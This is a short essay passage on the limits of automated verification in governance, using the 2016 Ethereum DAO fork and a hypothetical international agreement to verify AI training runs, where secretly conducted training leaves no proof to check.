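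A checker contributes much less to deciding what should follow from a verdict. In July 2016 everyone on Ethereum could see exactly what the DAO's program had done, but they disagreed about what to do in response, and the two sides chose different chains. A checker cannot supply the authority that Hadfield and Weingast describe for hard cases.

States that wanted to limit AI training together could agree to cut off chip supplies to any country whose large training runs lacked a valid proof, and each could check every proof for itself. But a country that trained a model in secret would submit no proof, so there would be nothing to reject. The others could treat a missing proof as a violation if they had another way to find out that the training had taken place, such as inspectors, satellites or records of chip sales.
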